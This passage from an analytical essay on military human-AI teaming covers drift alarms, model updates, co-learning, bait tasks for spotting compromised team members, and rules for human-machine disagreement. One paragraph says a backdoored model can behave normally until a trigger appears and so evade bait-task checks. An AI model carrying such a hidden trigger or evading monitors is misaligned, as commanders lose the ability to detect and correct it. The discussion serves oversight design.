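The 0.1 is halfway between an acceptable error rate of 5 percent and a worrying one of 15 percent. At 5 percent, the sum tends to fall by 0.05 per case and stays close to zero. At 15 percent, it tends to rise by 0.05 per case, and at that rate it would reach 2 after roughly 40 confirmed cases. The exact average is about 29 cases, because the sum can't fall below zero during a run without errors, but some alarms take much longer, so 40 is a sensible figure to plan with. Even if the error rate stays at 5 percent, chance will trigger an alarm about once every 300 cases. A higher alarm level would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

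In war, 40 confirmed cases are hard to find. If a headquarters finds out whether a recommendation was right in only one case out of 20, it needs 800 recommendations to collect 40. At an error rate of 15 percent, 120 of those would be wrong, 80 more than at the error rate before the change. A headquarters that handles 50 recommendations a day would use the degraded software for 16 days before the alarm went off.

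The cases a unit hears about may also be unrepresentative. Suppose it learns of every error but only one correct answer in five. If the true error rate is 5 percent, about 21 percent of its confirmed cases will be errors, and the alarm will go off although nothing has changed. A unit that rarely hears about its errors may miss a real increase. In both situations, the unit would do better to pick some cases at random and find out what happened in each.

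A team can monitor the software's inputs without knowing the outcomes. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, suggests counting how often a model receives data unlike its training data, which could reveal a change such as the first heavy snow on the day it happens. But this count can miss a change in what the inputs mean if they look the same, for instance if an enemy starts to carry weapons in ordinary ambulances. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, contrasts continuous monitoring with ad hoc monitoring, which finds problems only when users complain or someone does an occasional audit.

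### Why a better model can make the team worse

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data. This may raise its accuracy, but people have learned where the old model fails, and the new one may fail in different situations.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested how updating an AI adviser affects team performance. Online workers sorted 150 objects with an adviser that was right 80 percent of the time and whose errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Halfway through, some workers received an adviser that was right 85 percent of the time. Compared with no update, the team did better if the remaining errors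 were ones the workers already knew about, and worse if the adviser made new errors.

The payments show how this can happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and a worker has learned to accept the advice about everything else.

| Per 100 objects | Old adviser | New adviser without new errors | New adviser with 5 new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong advice about blue squares | 20 | 15 | 10 |
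| Wrong advice about other objects | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Earnings if the worker keeps the same habits | $3.20 | $3.20 | $2.20 |

With 5 new errors, the worker accepts 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones, earning $3.00 and losing $0.80. The worker ends up with almost a third less money even though the adviser has improved.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the table's last column the score is 75 out of 80, or 94 percent, so an update can score high and still be harmful. When the researchers retrained simple models that predicted things like hospital deaths and loan defaults, the scores ranged from 40 to 76 percent. They had increased the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, a much larger change than in most updates. The low scores therefore show that a more accurate model can have low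 compatibility with the old one, but they don't measure the compatibility of updates to systems already in service. Developers can make an update more compatible by penalizing new errors during retraining, but a large enough penalty reduces its accuracy.

People adapt, but slowly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on the answers of an AI system, which gave several confident but wrong answers. Their ability to tell when the system was right began to recover about 25 examples later, but they kept betting less, which held down the team's results. A crew that sees two or three cases a day would take more than a week to begin recovering.

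Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update changed a system. He also notes that copies of one system can diverge if each site updates its own copy with local data. An officer who moves from one brigade to another might then use a system with the same name but a different pattern of errors. Release notes, explanations that compare the old and new versions, and compatible updates could all help, but Hatherley thinks each has limits or risks.

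*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to show people what an update has changed. Participants corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the researchers offered an updated agent. Although participants knew that an update could make the agent worse, they tended to assume it had helped. They recognised harmful updates more often when they saw the old and new agents side by side on a grid where the agents' scores differed most. The researchers could find that grid because they had defined the correct score. Many military decisions have no such score, but developers can still look for cases where the two versions act differently and show those to the crew.

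A unit could therefore avoid updating a model during an operation unless the old version has a dangerous fault. Before the unit switches versions, the crew should see cases that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. An update also invalidates some of what the crew confirmed about the objective, so they should ask the crossroads question again.

### Can both sides learn together?

Some researchers want people and machines to adapt to each other during a mission, which they call co-learning. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model this with six quantities that change over time, including the person's expertise, the machine's competence, trust and the machine's authority. Authority rises with trust and shared awareness of the situation, and falls with uncertainty. With their example's weights, the equation is:

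change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

In a simulated hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, a person and an AI system weighed the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The team did reasonably well for the first 30 minutes, but then trust collapsed and the machine abruptly lost its authority. The balance between advantage and harm was favourable for only 44 percent of the hour, so the attack would have had to wait.

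Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model works, but they tested it without human participants and chose the weights and starting values themselves. They say authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but their equation doesn't guarantee this. With their starting values of 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, authority rises by 0.18 per unit of time, and it would still rise by about 0.02 if uncertainty jumped to 1. Other parts of the model can reduce authority, but a designer who wants uncertainty to limit authority would do better to set a fixed cut-off for uncertainty than to let high trust outweigh it.

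Evidence from human participants is limited. Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues on a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but didn't necessarily improve the team's performance. When people and software learn at the same time, each can also end up adapted to the other's earlier behaviour. This would happen if the officer started to check routes near the river because the software gets them wrong, while the software learned to avoid the river because she keeps rejecting those routes. Letting the software learn only between missions would avoid this, but it would adapt more slowly.

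### Finding a compromised team member

The drift described so far is accidental, but an enemy may also turn a member of the team to a different objective by taking over a vehicle, corrupting a model or manipulating an analyst. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes bait tasks to detect this. (The system is unrelated to the Air Force experiments of the same name.) A command centre mixes ordinary tasks with others whose answers it already knows, such as photographing an object it has planted or classifying an image that somebody has already checked. Members who fail have their software reinstalled, are retrained or, if they are human, are replaced.

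All the results come from simulation, and even the human analyst was simulated. Wan and colleagues assumed that attacks would succeed 30 percent of the time against ground vehicles, 10 percent against the AI system and 5 percent against analysts. Under the heaviest attack, fewer than 10 percent of missions succeeded without defences. The paper gives three figures for success with the full system, about 80, 70 and 60 percent. The simulated advantage is large whichever figure is used, but it depends on the assumed attack rates.

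The scoring rule may also react slowly to a member that turns against the team. To calculate a member's trust score, the paper adds 10 to both the number of tasks on which it agreed with the others and its total number of tasks, then divides the first sum by the second. The score also declines slowly with time. The command centre sends a bait task when the score falls below 0.3. A vehicle that is wrong from the start reaches that point after about 24 tasks. A vehicle with 50 good results before an enemy captures it would need more than 100 bad ones, because the earlier results keep its score high. The running sum would raise an alarm after three errors in a row, regardless of the earlier record.

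Honest analysts also make mistakes. An analyst who classifies 95 percent of known images correctly has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one of 20 bait tasks. Replacing analysts after a single failure, as the paper proposes, would soon leave the unit short of them. A corrupted model, by contrast, may behave normally until it sees a particular trigger, such as a certain mark on a vehicle's roof, and bait tasks without that trigger would never expose it. Bait tasks also provide confirmed cases for the running sum when a unit seldom learns what happened in real ones.

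### Judging the fit of the whole team

Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs research at the US Army War College, argues that commanders should judge how well the whole arrangement of people, machines and data fits its environment. He accepts that past reliability is a good guide when a model identifies vehicles, because someone can check the answer. It is a poorer guide when the model predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes a plan. Even the best available plan may fail, and a bad one may succeed by luck.

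He divides fit into three parts, with 13 proposed measures:

- Representation: whether the system shows the relevant facts accurately and makes its uncertainty visible.
- Inference: whether its explanations are plausible, consistent with other knowledge and useful for a decision.
- Output and adaptation: whether it leads to good decisions and improves with feedback.

In Pfaff's example, a model flags armoured vehicles that are too far apart for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Staff suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, and look for radio signals or supply trucks that would support one explanation over the other. The staff would rescore all the measures in each such cycle and watch the trend in the scores.

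This approach is attractive mainly because it covers failures that measuring a model's accuracy would miss. Software may find the best route every time and still harm the team if nobody has entered the hospital's new location. It is less clear whether anyone can measure fit before something goes wrong. Pfaff concedes that "a full determination cannot be made before execution". If staff can recognise a good fit only by its good results, commanders can't use the concept to spot problems in advance.

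Some of the measures work in advance. An exercise can include a deliberate change, such as moving the hospital, and testers can time how long it takes until both the people and the system hold the new objective. They can also check whether the system's confidence figures are accurate. Pfaff also suggests scoring how well a model detects anomalies, by combining the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of real anomalies it finds. But checking confidence figures and scoring anomaly detection are both tests of reliability, so fit partly depends on the kind of evidence he considers insufficient. His distinction between facts and predictions is also less sharp than it sounds, because although nobody can verify a plan in advance, many predictions about where an enemy will move overnight can be checked by morning.

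Measures that rely on the staff's own judgement are weaker. The false label on the school in Minab agreed with the official database and the military base next door, so staff who scored it for plausibility and consistency might well have rated it highly. Rising scores can also mislead, as another of Pfaff's examples suggests. People of the prehistoric Natufian culture hunted only the largest male gazelles in a herd, which worked well until, over generations, the animals became too small to be a good source of food. Similarly, an officer who plans faster each month with AI may be losing the ability to plan without it. The monthly scores won't show this unless the officer sometimes plans with the software off.

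Researchers could test Pfaff's argument by scoring several teams on fit and on the reliability of their models, putting the teams through an exercise with unexpected changes, and seeing which score better predicted the results. If fit predicted them no better than reliability did, a commander would have little reason to collect 13 measures. Until someone runs this test, fit is most useful as a list of things to check, and a high fit score isn't a good reason to accept an unreliable model.

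### Who yields when people and machine disagree

Exchanging data and comparing thresholds can show why the human and the machine disagree, but the team also needs a rule for what to do when there is no time to finish these steps.

A commander can remain responsible without winning every disagreement with a machine, because she can decide beforehand when its answer should stand. Shackelford and Lilly (2026), in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, argue that leaders must remain the "fulcrum" of command. People are accountable for what happens and often know things that nobody entered into the software. But people can also be wrong about the facts, as on the *Vincennes*, and the F-16's collision avoidance system could not save an unconscious pilot if it had to wait for the pilot's approval.

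The other option is to follow whichever has the better record, the officer or the software. Hatherley objects that which one ranks higher depends on the comparison. The software may be better than officers in general but worse than this officer, and better in this region but worse at night. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to another.

Even if everyone agrees on whether the software or the officer is more accurate, that doesn't settle what to do when the two disagree. Suppose the software classifies both hostile and civilian vehicles correctly 90 percent of the time and the officer does so 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the two kinds of vehicle are equally common. The software is right and the officer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent. When they disagree, the officer is therefore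 right 8 times out of 26, or 31 percent of the time. If the software classifies a vehicle as hostile, the officer classifies it as civilian, and the team follows the software because it is more accurate, the team will attack a vehicle that has a 31 percent chance of being civilian.

It is safer to let the rule depend on what a mistake would cost and who can settle the question:

| Situation | Who yields | Example |
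|---|---|---|
| The act is irreversible and waiting costs little | whoever wants to act | an attack on a building |
| Waiting is likely to be fatal, and the act is within limits set beforehand | whoever wants to wait | a missile about to hit the ship |
| One side has directly observed the disputed fact | the other side | the driver can see that the bridge has gone |
| The dispute is about priorities or the law | the machine, to the accountable person, who must obey the law | which patients to move first |

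These rules can conflict. For example, a driver may be sure he sees an intact bridge when a sensor has detected a crack underneath it. Driving onto the bridge is the irreversible act, so the convoy should wait.

The team can estimate how long an attack is worth delaying. Suppose there is a 31 percent chance that a vehicle is civilian, and the team rates the harm of attacking a civilian vehicle at 100. If another pass by a drone would reveal the mistake 80 percent of the time, waiting for it avoids an expected harm of 0.31 × 0.8 × 100, or about 25. The team should wait if the delay would do less harm than that. It should also set a time limit and decide in advance what happens when it runs out, so that the delay doesn't continue without anyone having chosen it.

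### When the link fails

A broken communications link is most dangerous while the objective is changing. Suppose a commander radios a drone to stay out of a village and gets no reply. The commander can't tell whether the drone missed the order or its reply got lost. Asking for more confirmations doesn't solve this, because the last message can always go missing. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain they agree.

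The team can still keep a lost message from doing much harm. The drone applies a tighter limit as soon as it receives it, but applies a looser one only after it has confirmed it and the commander has answered. If her answer gets lost, the drone keeps to the tighter limit. Until she knows which limit the drone is using, she plans as if it were the looser one.

If a drone's permission to enter a village expires at a set time, its commander knows how long she must allow for the drone being there. If the permission lasts 30 minutes and she renewed it at 14:00, the drone might enter the village until 14:30, provided that its clock is right, so she can keep her own troops out until then. This arrangement is suitable only when doing less is safer. That is not the case for a gun that protects a ship from missiles, so the ship's commander may want its permission to continue until somebody cancels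 it.

People who lose contact with their commander have more knowledge to act on than software does. Under mission command, subordinates act on their commander's intent without waiting for instructions, and *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage through AI-Driven Data Management* cites a model by Witt and Matei in which managing unequal information is central to this approach. A lieutenant who has heard nothing for two hours can guess what the captain would want now. Software may also infer what is wanted, but its inference can resemble that of the drone that left the bridge. It should therefore have less freedom to change its goal when it is cut off than when it can request instructions.

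When the link returns, each side will have acted on its own and collected data the other lacks, and the two may hold different revisions. They should compare revision numbers, exchange what they observed and did, and confirm the objective again before the machine regains its permission. Madison and colleagues expect communications to fail more often as AI spreads, so teams may have to do this several times a day.

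This is much easier with a log on both sides. For each important decision, it should record:

- the revision of the objective and the version of the model in use
- the data each side had, with their age and source
- what each side recommended before it knew the other's answer
- who yielded, and under which rule
- what turned out to be true, if anyone finds out

The log should include decisions on which the people and the machine agreed, and the unit should investigate a random sample of them. People notice disagreements anyway, but when the people and the machine make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to review the decision.
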